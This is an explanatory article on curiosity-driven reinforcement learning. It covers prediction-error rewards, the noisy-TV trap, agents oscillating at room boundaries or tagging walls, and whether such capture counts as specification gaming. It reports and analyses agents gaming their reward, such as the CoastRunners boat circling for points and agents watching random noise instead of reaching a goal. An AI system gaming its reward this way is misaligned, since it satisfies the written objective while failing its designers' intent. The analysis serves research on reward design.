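# Curiosity traps and agents that game their own intrinsic reward

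## How a learning agent comes to reward itself for curiosity

In a curiosity trap, a learning program keeps collecting reward for being surprised while learning nothing and getting no closer to its task. The standard example is a television that changes channels at random. A program rewarded for each wrong prediction can keep collecting reward by watching the television for as long as it stays on. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, because designers often have the program compute part of its own reward. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described curiosity rewards of this kind in 1991, and by 2017 other researchers had made them work for agents that learn from images of a game screen.

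### A maze with one reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents (programs that learn) in a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal. At each time step it receives an observation (the view from where it stands) and picks one of four actions: move forwards, look 15 degrees left, look 15 degrees right, or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observations, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward.

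"More reward" needs a definition, since an agent may have to choose between a little now and a lot later. The usual choice is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 270 steps away adds only about 0.07 to the current return.

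The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Many algorithms learn to predict this value and then treat a rise in the prediction like a reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such an agent can learn before it reaches the final goal. In a maze, once the agent has reached the goal a few times, it predicts a high value for the last doorway, then for the corridor leading to it, and so on backwards through the maze.

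All of this depends on a first success. Until then, every return the agent has seen is zero, so it predicts zero value everywhere and has no basis for preferring one change of policy to another. It begins by acting more or less at random, which is unlikely to get it across nine rooms. In a toy maze where exactly one of four actions is right at each of twenty steps, random choice succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. The odds are better in real mazes, where an agent can recover from wrong turns, but they can still be too low in practice. The agent that Burda and colleagues rewarded only at the goal never found it in any trial.

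A designer could write a denser reward, such as one for getting nearer to the goal, but this is hard to do well. In a maze, rewarding the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal leads it into dead ends. The designer also has to write a new reward for each task. The alternative is a reward that requires no knowledge of the task.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The environment or the designer gives an agent extrinsic reward for doing the task, such as 1 point for reaching the end of a maze. The agent computes intrinsic reward from its own state of knowledge, for example from its prediction errors.

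Psychologists drew a version of this distinction first, and Barto recounts the findings that led them to it. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. In experiments that Harry Harlow published in 1950, rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any food or water as a reward. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn that exploring tends to lead to food, which suggests that exploration isn't merely a learned way of getting food. The two kinds of motivation are easier to separate in a computer program, where someone has specified both rewards, but Barto doubts that a sharp line separates them in animals. He sees a continuum, with exploration and play at the end where the benefit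 to survival is real but indirect.

The agent then learns from a combined reward:

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic reward, and β a weight that sets how much curiosity counts. There is no settled way to choose β. Burda and colleagues used 0.01, without tuning, on five Atari games with rare rewards, and the bonus improved the score in four of them. *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a weight that fades as training goes on, βₜ = β₀(1 − κ)ᵗ, where κ is the rate of decay, so that the agent explores early and attends to its task later.

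A small β may not keep the intrinsic part small unless the intrinsic reward fades over time, because that reward can arrive at every step. Suppose γ = 0.99, β = 0.01, and the curiosity reward is 1 at every step, indefinitely. Its weighted, discounted return is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. This equals the whole reward for reaching the goal, and it is about fifteen times the goal's discounted value from 270 steps away.

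### Prediction error as a reward

The most direct way to put a number on surprise is to have the agent make predictions and measure how wrong they are. Suppose that the agent faces an open doorway. Call its present observation x and its chosen action, moving forwards, a. The forward model, the part of the agent that predicts the next observation from the present one and the action, makes a guess about the view from the other side. It does not guess every pixel. A separate function φ turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and the forward model f predicts those. The agent then steps through, receives the actual next observation x′, and computes its features φ(x′). The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

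rⁱ = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. If the forward model predicted (0.2, 0.9) and the outcome was (0.2, 0.4), the reward is 0.25. A perfect prediction earns no reward. This form of intrinsic reward is called prediction-error curiosity.

Burda and colleagues derive this formula from a more general one. Let the forward model assign a probability p to each possible outcome, and let the reward be the surprisal of what actually happened:

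rⁱ = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

With natural logarithms, the reward is about 0.01 for an outcome the model considered 99% likely and about 4.6 for one it considered 1% likely. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on f(x, a), the surprisal equals the squared error up to a scaling factor and a constant, so the two versions mostly behave alike.

The choice of φ matters. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues compared the options, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. More surprisingly, features from an untrained network with random weights did quite well.

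The forward model learns to reduce its prediction error, while the policy learns to find places where that error is large. When the agent first enters a room, its predictions there are poor, so the reward is high. As the forward model learns to predict the room, the reward falls, and the policy has to take the agent elsewhere to keep the reward up. With luck, the agent eventually reaches the goal this way.

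In the nine-room maze, the agent with the added curiosity reward typically ended up reaching the goal every time. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had already found much the same in a maze built from the video game *Doom*, where the agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest. When the vest was 270 steps away along the best route, a standard learning algorithm scored 0% and the same algorithm with curiosity scored 100%. At 350 steps, the curious agent still got a perfect score in 66% of runs. They ran each method only three times for these comparisons, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and 100%. When they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers as a control, none of the agents reached the goal, which shows that the extra reward helped only if it tracked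 what the agent failed to predict.

### The coin and the unread book

The designer assumes that large prediction errors mark places where the agent has something to learn. A prediction can fail for two quite different reasons, and whether the assumption holds depends on which one applies.

Someone about to flip a fair coin cannot predict the result, however long they study the coin. Uncertainty that no amount of learning removes is called irreducible, or aleatoric, from the Latin for dice. Someone holding an unread book cannot predict the first sentence of page 40 either, but can open the book and look. Uncertainty that comes from ignorance, and that learning removes, is called reducible, or epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing the questions of whether a coin will land head or tail and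 whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but before the coin lands they can find only the second answer, by checking a dictionary.

Both kinds of uncertainty are often present at once. Someone flipping an unfamiliar coin doesn't know how the next flip will land or whether the coin is fair. As *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains, a thousand flips remove almost all doubt about the coin's bias, but the next flip is still just as random.

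The trouble for a curiosity reward is that a single prediction looks the same in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a learner who knows for certain that a coin is fair, and a learner who considers every possible bias equally likely, both give heads a probability of exactly 1/2. Now give the second learner's forward model two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. The first flip of either coin earns a surprisal of log 2, about 0.69. After a hundred flips the model has caught on to the two-headed coin and earns about 0.01 per flip from it, while the fair coin still earns about 0.69. In general, if q stands for the true probabilities of the outcomes and p for the forward model's,

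average surprisal = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) measures how random the outcomes really are. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth, and it is zero when the model is exactly right. Learning can shrink only the second term, but the agent collects both. (The squared-error reward splits in the same way, with the variance of the outcome in place of the entropy.)

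Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what the learner can observe and what its model can represent. For example, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that anyone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise treat the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty as relative to the setting.

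In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that "epistemic" and "reducible" should not be used as synonyms. In Young's example, an unknown bit determines the answer at one location, but all the training data come from another location, where the answers are coin flips unrelated to the bit. More of these data would teach the learner nothing about the bit, although a single observation at the first location would reveal it. This seems to matter more for an exploring agent than for a program that learns from a fixed dataset, because the agent's actions determine which data it receives. For such an agent, uncertainty is reducible if the agent can do something to reduce it.

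### How good the designer's bet is

Burda and colleagues expect high prediction error where the agent has spent little time and where the dynamics are complex. In a maze, the designer wants the agent to head for unfamiliar places. Complexity is a less reliable guide, because understanding something complex may be of no use.

The researchers tested this idea fairly hard by removing the extrinsic reward. Their agents learned from curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and the researchers looked at the game score only afterwards. Agents using random features outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games, and agents using learned features did so in 75%. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more irregular and less predictable pattern, so the agent scored points as a by-product of making its surroundings harder to predict.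 The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returns the player to the start of the game, which the forward model already predicts well.

It is less clear how far this carries over to other settings. In a few games the curious agent did worse than random play. Curiosity also does little for an agent that cannot perform the one manoeuvre it needs. The *Super Mario Bros.* agent of Pathak and colleagues stalled at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear, and it had no way of finding out that there was anything on the far side. Game designers also lay out their levels so that playing well brings new things to see, and Burda and colleagues suggest that this is why curiosity and score so often go together. Success in such games is therefore decent evidence that curiosity helps in worlds that people built to reward exploration, but much weaker evidence that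 it would help in a warehouse or on a street.

The two rewards also differ in a way that high scores can hide. The agent can collect the 1 at the end of the maze only by getting there, but it can collect curiosity reward wherever the forward model keeps being wrong, even if there is nothing there to learn. Barto insists that the source of the reward, even when it sits inside the same robot or animal, lies outside the part that learns to act, so that this part "cannot exert complete control" over it. Pathak and colleagues build their agent this way, with a reward generator separate from the policy. The policy cannot set the reward directly, but it determines where the agent goes and what it observes, and the forward model's errors depend on that. The agent might therefore be able to exploit its own reward by continuing to collect it without learning.

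## How a source of noise captures a curious agent

Suppose a maze contains a television, and one of the agent's actions switches it to a random channel. When training starts, the forward model predicts everything badly, so the agent earns a large curiosity reward both for turning a corner and for changing the channel. It has no reason yet to prefer either.

The reward for visiting a corridor shrinks with each visit, eventually to almost nothing, as the forward model learns to predict it. The forward model also learns which pictures the television shows and how often each comes up, so its error falls a little. But it cannot learn which picture will come next, so the error, and with it the reward, levels off well above zero.

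Because of this difference, the agent's value estimates rise first for the spot in front of the television, where reward keeps arriving, then for the doorway, then for the corridor. Value spreads backward in the same way when an agent learns the route to a goal. The policy changes to match, so the agent heads for the television from farther and farther away and leaves it less often. Some rooms it has never entered might give high reward for a while, but the agent estimates values from the rewards it has received, and by now nearly all of them come from the television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, though Schmidhuber was already working on it in 1991.

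In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured the process in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells show a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half show a fresh random pattern on every visit. The agent starts just on the noisy side of the border between the halves. Within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error was spending almost no time in the learnable half.

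At the end of training, the agent's forward model had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells (as a distance, not squared). A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, on any pattern, so the agent had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of its world. An agent with no curiosity, which moved at random, got the error down to 2.35. Bhaskara and Wang built the grid to show the problem, and few environments are half noise, so the speed of capture probably doesn't carry over to other settings.

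### What a perfect model still pays

One might hope that capture is a symptom of poor learning and that a better forward model would cure it. It would not, because a model that is exactly right still leaves the entropy term in the average surprisal:

expected reward = H(q) = −Σ q log q

where q runs over the true probabilities of the outcomes. As Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study, an agent with a perfect model will therefore seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. Better learning removes the reward from everything learnable and leaves the agent with a ranking of places by how random they are.

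The squared-error reward has the same problem. Let y be the features of the next observation, μ their average over all the possible outcomes, and c the forward model's prediction. Then

E‖c − y‖² = ‖c − μ‖² + E‖y − μ‖²

The first term is zero if the model predicts the average, which is the best it can do. The second term is the variance of the outcome, and no prediction can reduce it.

For example, suppose a television shows one of ten pictures at every step, each with probability 1/10. Each picture's features are a "one-hot" list of ten numbers, with a 1 in that picture's position and 0 everywhere else. The best prediction is 0.1 in every position. Whichever picture appears, the squared error is 0.9² for the position with the 1, plus 0.1² for each of the other nine, or 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. The agent receives this 0.9 as reward at every step, however long it watches. If the forward model instead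 gives each picture its correct probability and the reward is surprisal, the agent receives log 10, about 2.30, at every step.

Which source of noise an agent prefers can depend on which of the two rewards it earns. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, whereas variance also depends on how far apart their features are. Suppose a second screen flips at random between two pictures whose features are a distance of 4 apart. Its entropy is log 2, about 0.69, less than that of the ten-picture television. But each picture lies a distance of 2 from the average, so the variance is 4, far more than the television's 0.9. An agent that earns squared error would leave the television for the two-picture screen, while an agent that earns surprisal would stay.

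### When the television beats the goal

Whether an agent stays at the television also depends on what it gives up by staying. In the general form given in the blog post *Goal Hijacking*, an endless stream of intrinsic reward outweighs the goal when the stream's discounted sum exceeds the goal's discounted value plus any intrinsic reward the agent collects on the way to the goal. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

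Put the ten-picture television at the agent's starting point, and let γ = 0.99. An agent that watches indefinitely collects a discounted curiosity reward of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. The maze has nine rooms. In each of them the forward model's squared error is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, so a room pays at most 2 in total and all nine pay at most 18. The goal pays an extrinsic reward of 1 after 50 steps, worth 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 at the start, and reaching it ends the run. With β as the weight on curiosity, the two options are worth

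television: 90β

goal: 0.605 + at most 18β

| β | Television | Goal, with the rooms still new (at most) | Goal, with the rooms fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.785 | 0.605 |
| 0.0075 | 0.675 | 0.74 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.695 | 0.605 |

Watching the television yields more reward than going to the goal at β = 0.01, but less at β = 0.005. The two are equal when 90β = 0.605 + 18β, which gives β ≈ 0.0084.

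That threshold applies only while the rooms on the way to the goal still produce intrinsic reward. Once the forward model has learned them, the trip to the goal is worth only 0.605, and watching the television is worth more for any β above 0.605/90 ≈ 0.0067. At a β between the two thresholds, such as 0.0075, an agent could begin by heading for the goal and switch to the television later, when the rest of the maze has become predictable. A designer who checked on the agent early in training might see nothing wrong.

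Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, liken this behaviour to procrastination, and the arithmetic fits the comparison rather well. At β = 0.01, one more picture is worth 0.009 to the agent. By putting off the goal one step, it loses 1% of 0.605, or about 0.006. The agent therefore does better to watch one more picture, after which it faces the same choice again.

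All of this assumes that the agent has already found the goal and learned its value. Before its first success, the agent estimates the goal's value as zero, so it chooses the television if the television offers more reward than the rooms. This is true for every positive β, since 90β is always more than 18β, so lowering β doesn't change the choice. This case seems more worrying to me, since designers add curiosity precisely to get an agent to its first success.

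Raising the extrinsic reward has a related problem. *Goal Hijacking* notes that a designer could in principle always make the goal's reward large enough to outweigh the noise. In the example, with β = 0.01 and familiar rooms, a reward of 1.5 would be enough. If the goal were 270 steps away, the reward would have to be about 14, and a designer who already knows the distance has less need of curiosity to find the goal.

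The trap also depends on how runs end. Suppose that a new run begins as soon as the agent reaches the goal, and that the agent's return includes curiosity reward from the new run. The agent could then reach the goal first and go back to the television in the next run, for 0.605 + 0.605 × 0.90 ≈ 1.15. This is more than the 0.90 from never leaving the television, so the agent would choose the goal even at β = 0.01. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) let curiosity returns continue past the end of a game and found that agents explore more that way. They did this because an agent that loses all future curiosity reward when it dies may become too cautious, but in this example the choice would also weaken the trap.

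### The television in the nine-room maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen noise capture an agent in the games of their large-scale study, so they built an environment to test for it. They added a television to the nine-room maze where curious agents had learned to reach the goal reliably, and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The rest of the task stayed the same. They ran the maze with and without the television, using both random and learned features.

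The television slowed learning drastically but did not always prevent it. When the researchers ran the experiment for long enough, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. Other accounts of the experiment leave this out. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) overstates the result by describing the agent as learning to switch channels forever. OpenAI, where Burda and Edwards worked, wrote more carefully that such an agent "sometimes gets trapped". The curves in the large-scale study average only three runs each, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

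Burda and colleagues don't explain how the successful agents escaped. The worked example suggests one possibility. The agent can take some random steps towards the goal, as learning agents do, with β still at 0.01 and the rooms still familiar. After 10 steps, the television behind it is worth 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81 and the goal ahead is worth 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so an agent that knows both values turns back. After 20 steps, both are worth about 0.74. Beyond that point the goal is worth more, so an agent that gets there by chance carries on and completes the trip. Each completed trip strengthens its estimate of the route. The first trip needs more luck, because the agent has no estimate of the goal's value to guide it. If this is roughly what happened, we would expect long delays and success in only some runs, which is what Burda and colleagues saw.

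### Traps without a television

A television that plays random channels is a contrived object, and it would be reassuring if capture required one. It doesn't. OpenAI distinguishes three sources of prediction error:

1. The forward model has seen too few similar examples to generalise from. The error is high because the situation is new.
2. The outcome is random.
3. The forward model lacks information that it would need, or it is too limited to represent how the outcome comes about.

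A designer wants to reward only the first. OpenAI blames the second and third alike for the noisy-TV problem. (The paper on random network distillation adds a fourth source, in which a good enough model exists but the training process fails to find it.)

A coin toss is unpredictable because of missing information if nobody measures the coin's physical state. The random numbers in a computer program are unpredictable because the model is limited. They usually come from a deterministic formula that a neural network is very unlikely to work out from the results. The noise on the television in a simulated maze is presumably generated this way, so even the standard example of a noisy TV may contain no true randomness.

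*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division, using a statistical formula that splits expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the outcome. Bias is the error the model would make on average across the datasets it could have learned from. Variance here is how much the model's predictions depend on the particular data it did learn from, and it shrinks with more experience. A curious agent should seek high variance, but it observes only the total error, which can be large because of any of the three.

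### Sticky actions in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Random outcomes caused trouble in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had no television added to it. The player explores a first level of 24 rooms, collecting keys and avoiding deadly obstacles. The game is largely deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising one successful sequence of key presses. Researchers often prevent this with "sticky actions", which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced. At every time step, the game has a fixed probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing its new one.

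At the end of training, Burda and Edwards's team found their prediction-error agent going back and forth between two rooms, although OpenAI had expected curiosity to drive it through the rooms. When the agent stands close to the edge of a room, the forward model cannot predict whether one more step will take it across, because of the sticky actions. The team saw similar behaviour in two other games, *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

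Actions are sticky everywhere in the game, so why would the agent settle at a boundary? The variance formula gives a plausible answer. If the game repeats the old action with probability s, and the old and new actions lead to views with features a and b, the variance of the outcome is

s(1 − s)‖a − b‖²

The factor s(1 − s) is the same everywhere in the game. In the middle of a room, the two possible views differ only by a slight shift of the player's figure, so ‖a − b‖ is small. At the boundary, one of the views shows a different room, so ‖a − b‖ is large.

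The agent's final score averaged 400. An agent with the same learning algorithm and no curiosity reward averaged 2,497, and one with a curiosity reward based on random network distillation (which doesn't require the agent to predict what happens next) averaged 8,152. Capture may not be the only reason for the low score. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) notes that sticky actions also make a game harder to play, because the agent has less control and dies more easily, so it may discover many rooms and still score poorly. But all three agents played with sticky actions, so the extra difficulty alone doesn't explain why the prediction-error agent scored less than the agent without curiosity. Its oscillation between rooms is a fairly direct explanation.

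### Tagging walls

Savinov and colleagues found a trap with no obvious randomness. They trained agents to find a goal in DeepMind Lab, a simulator of three-dimensional mazes. The standard actions include firing a laser-like gadget, which was useless for this task. An agent with the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues still kept firing it at the walls until it ran out of ammunition.

Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the result of tagging a wall should be predictable in theory, but that predicting it apparently takes a deeper knowledge of physics than the agent's forward model had. The model's prediction error therefore persisted, and the agent received the same reward as if the wall had responded at random. A larger model might have learned to predict the marks and so freed the agent, whereas no model could learn to predict coin flips.

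To measure how much exploration the agents lost, Savinov and colleagues removed the reward at the goal and counted how many cells of the maze each agent visited. On a score proportional to that count, the curious agent got 72, against 191 for an agent that received no reward. The curious agent's coverage rose early in training and then declined, much as one would expect if the learnable rewards faded first. Removing the firing action barely helped. The curious agent then scored 87, against 217 for the agent without curiosity. From the videos, the researchers suspect that it was getting stuck near walls with varied textures, because a small movement there changes the whole view.

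Savinov and colleagues were promoting a rival method, based on a memory of past observations, so they had an interest in finding fault with this one. But they first checked that their version of it reproduced the published results in the *Doom* maze, they averaged results over 30 runs, and they did not choose the actions to cause trouble. The damage was smaller when the agent was rewarded for reaching the goal. In a maze where the goal was always some distance away, the curious agent averaged a reward of 11.2 and the agent without curiosity 8.6, with wide variation between runs. So a trap that cripples pure exploration can still let an agent that receives some extrinsic reward do about as well as it would have without curiosity, or slightly better.

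### Noise that the agent can switch on

In several of these cases the agent produces its own surprises by changing the channel, firing at the wall or stepping back and forth across a boundary. Burda and colleagues single out the agent that is itself the source of randomness, because "it can reward itself without making any actual progress". Noise the agent produces is worse than noise it comes across, for reasons involving distance, how policies learn, and the features.

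A television that the agent can switch on from anywhere is a stronger trap than one fixed in a room, because moving away doesn't make it less rewarding to watch. In the worked example, with β = 0.01 and familiar rooms, the agent prefers the goal to a fixed television once it is about 20 steps along the 50-step route. If it carries the television with it, watching is worth 0.90 at every point on the route, and the goal is worth more only within about the last ten steps (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). The agent would then have to stray about 40 steps by chance before it preferred the goal.

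A policy improves by comparing actions. If static covers the agent's view at every step regardless of what it does, every action earns the same extra reward, so the comparison doesn't change. The extra reward still gives the agent a reason to avoid ending the run. If one particular action causes the noise, that action earns the extra reward, and the policy learns to repeat it.

The large-scale study contains an accidental example of noise that an agent can't control. Burda and colleagues had a single curious agent play both sides of *Pong*, and its rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent. The agent's policy then deteriorated. It was getting plenty of surprise, but its actions no longer had any effect, so it could learn nothing useful from them.

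The features matter because one popular way of filtering out noise fails when the agent's own actions trigger the noise. Pathak and colleagues train φ by having a network predict which action the agent took from the features of the observations before and after it. Leaves blowing in the background don't help with this prediction, so φ can ignore them, and the forward model no longer has to predict them. But if the agent has a button that changes the channel, the best evidence that it pressed the button is a new picture on the screen. To use that evidence, φ has to give different pictures different features, so it preserves the information that the forward model cannot predict.

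*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested agents in a three-room maze with either a wall of random static in the middle room or an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The existing curiosity methods in the comparison explored less in both versions, particularly the one with the idle action, as the argument above predicts. However, the photograph filled the agent's whole view, while the static covered one wall of one room, so the difference between the versions may come partly from the amount of noise.

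Their second test used only noise that the agent triggered itself. The agent drives a car in a valley, and the researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins to measure how many it visited. They then gave the agent an extra control. Setting it above zero froze the car and returned random numbers in place of its true position and speed. An agent using curiosity with the features of Pathak and colleagues visited 91% of the bins without the extra control and 13% with it. Some loss was likely, because an agent that set the control at random would spend about half its steps frozen. But the most robust method in the comparison lost only 12% of its coverage, while this one lost 86%. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar pattern in mazes of four and six rooms. An agent with plain squared-error curiosity explored the mazes well, but hardly explored them once the researchers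 added a television that its actions could trigger.

A curious agent learns whatever behaviour triggers a source of noise, and sometimes that behaviour also helps with the task. In the Atari game *Bowling*, OpenAI's curious agent played better than agents trained directly on a version of the score. OpenAI's best guess is that the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes in a way that is hard to predict after a strike. The agent had to learn to bowl to see the flashing.

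## Whether capture by noise is specification gaming

The agent that bowls to see a flashing scoreboard and the agent that stays in front of a television respond to the same reward. The bowling agent looks like a success, while the one watching television does extremely well by the standard written into its program but fails by the designer's. Researchers call this specification gaming. Capture by noise mostly fits the term, though how well depends on what the designer wanted curiosity to achieve.

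### Scoring well and failing anyway

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a designer wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over and collected the reward without stacking anything.

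Simply failing at a task isn't specification gaming. The *Super Mario Bros.* agent that stalled at a pit had stopped reaching anything new, so it was presumably earning little curiosity reward by then. It did badly on the written objective as well as the intended one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical version. They compare two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true objective, over a set of policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

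J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so an agent can score higher on one by switching to a policy that scores lower on the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house. Its owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewarded cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it would never reverse the owner's ranking, although it would miss some differences. So a proxy can sometimes leave things out safely. As a rough guide, the things it leaves out should together matter no more than any single thing it includes.

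### Two rankings of the same maze

Prediction error has a different defect from the cleaning robot's proxy, because it pays for something worthless. The earlier example of a ten-picture television and nine rooms shows the effect. Suppose that the forward model starts by predicting zero for every feature of the television picture. Its squared error is then 1 at first and falls to 0.9, where it stays. In each room the error starts at 1 and can fall to almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two policies compare as follows:

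| Policy | Prediction error collected | Total fall in prediction error | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the television | about 90 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Go through the rooms to the goal | at most 18 | up to 9 | 0.605 |

Prediction error ranks the two policies in the wrong order whether the designer wanted the agent to learn, which the third column measures, or to find the goal.

Skalse and colleagues' definition covers only rewards that depend on the current situation and action, whereas a curiosity reward also depends on what the forward model has already learned. But once the forward model has learned everything it can, its errors level off and the reward becomes fixed, so the definition applies directly. The mismatch between reward and purpose is also greatest at this point, because the agent receives no reward in the rooms and 0.9 per step at the television.

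In practice the agent usually learns from extrinsic and curiosity reward combined, and the sum can favor the wrong agent even when β is small enough that reaching the goal scores higher than watching the television. At β = 0.005, for example, going to the goal through familiar rooms earns 0.605 and watching the television earns 0.45. An agent that reaches the goal on half of its attempts and otherwise stands still in a familiar room earns about 0.30, which is less than the agent that watches television, even though it is better at the task.

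A smaller β narrows this gap without closing it. At β = 0.005, an agent watching the television outscores any such agent that reaches the goal less than about 74% of the time. At β = 0.001, this threshold is about 15%. Agents rarely reach the goal at the start of training, which is when the combined reward needs to guide them toward it.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent may use any policy, including partly random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This remains true when the agent is limited to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

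Their result for a finite list of policies is more encouraging. An unhackable proxy then exists that isn't just the true objective in disguise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem lacked, which is that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. Two policies always lie on a line. If the list contains only the television policy and the goal policy, a proxy can rank them correctly, rank them wrongly or tie them. A correct ranking is the same as the true one, and a tie gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. With longer lists, a proxy can tie some policies and rank the others correctly. However, a neural network that adjusts its policy by small steps isn't choosing from a short list.

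The proof that nearly every proxy is hackable depends on a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as canonical but particularly strict, and that Skalse and colleagues themselves call arguably too strict. A proxy fails the test if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if no agent would ever come across that pair in training. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The proof therefore shows that a curiosity reward could go wrong, as almost any reward could, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

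### The boat race

The best-known case of specification gaming is from the video game *CoastRunners*. Most people would say the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

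The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The lagoon and the television both offer nearby reward that doesn't run out, and an agent has to leave it to do what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a distant outcome easier to learn. Designers add curiosity to agents for much the same reason.

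Shaping rewards can be safe if they are "potential-based". The designer gives every situation s a fixed number Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ pays

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If we ignore discounting (γ = 1), an agent that goes round in a circle gains nothing, because each rise in Φ is cancelled by a fall. In *CoastRunners*, by contrast, the agent keeps its points when it comes round again. An agent rewarded for prediction error also keeps its reward, so the 0.9 it receives for one random picture is never cancelled later.

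Prediction-error curiosity has some built-in protection against loops, which a fixed score lacks. A boat circling in a lagoon is repetitive, so a forward model that could follow its movements would learn to predict them. The curiosity reward would then fade, giving a curious agent a reason to leave. A source of noise removes this protection, because the agent can repeat the same action forever without the result becoming predictable.

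The boat race is a purer example of gaming in one respect, because the agent got no reward for finishing the race, which was the intended objective. In the maze with a television, the designer did reward the agent for reaching the goal, but also added an intrinsic reward that could compete with that objective.

### One reward in three games

The curious agents that learned to play games without extrinsic reward are a good test of whether the curiosity reward itself is at fault. They all used prediction-error curiosity, and the researchers didn't redesign it for each game. If the reward were simply wrong, we would expect the agents to play badly in every game.

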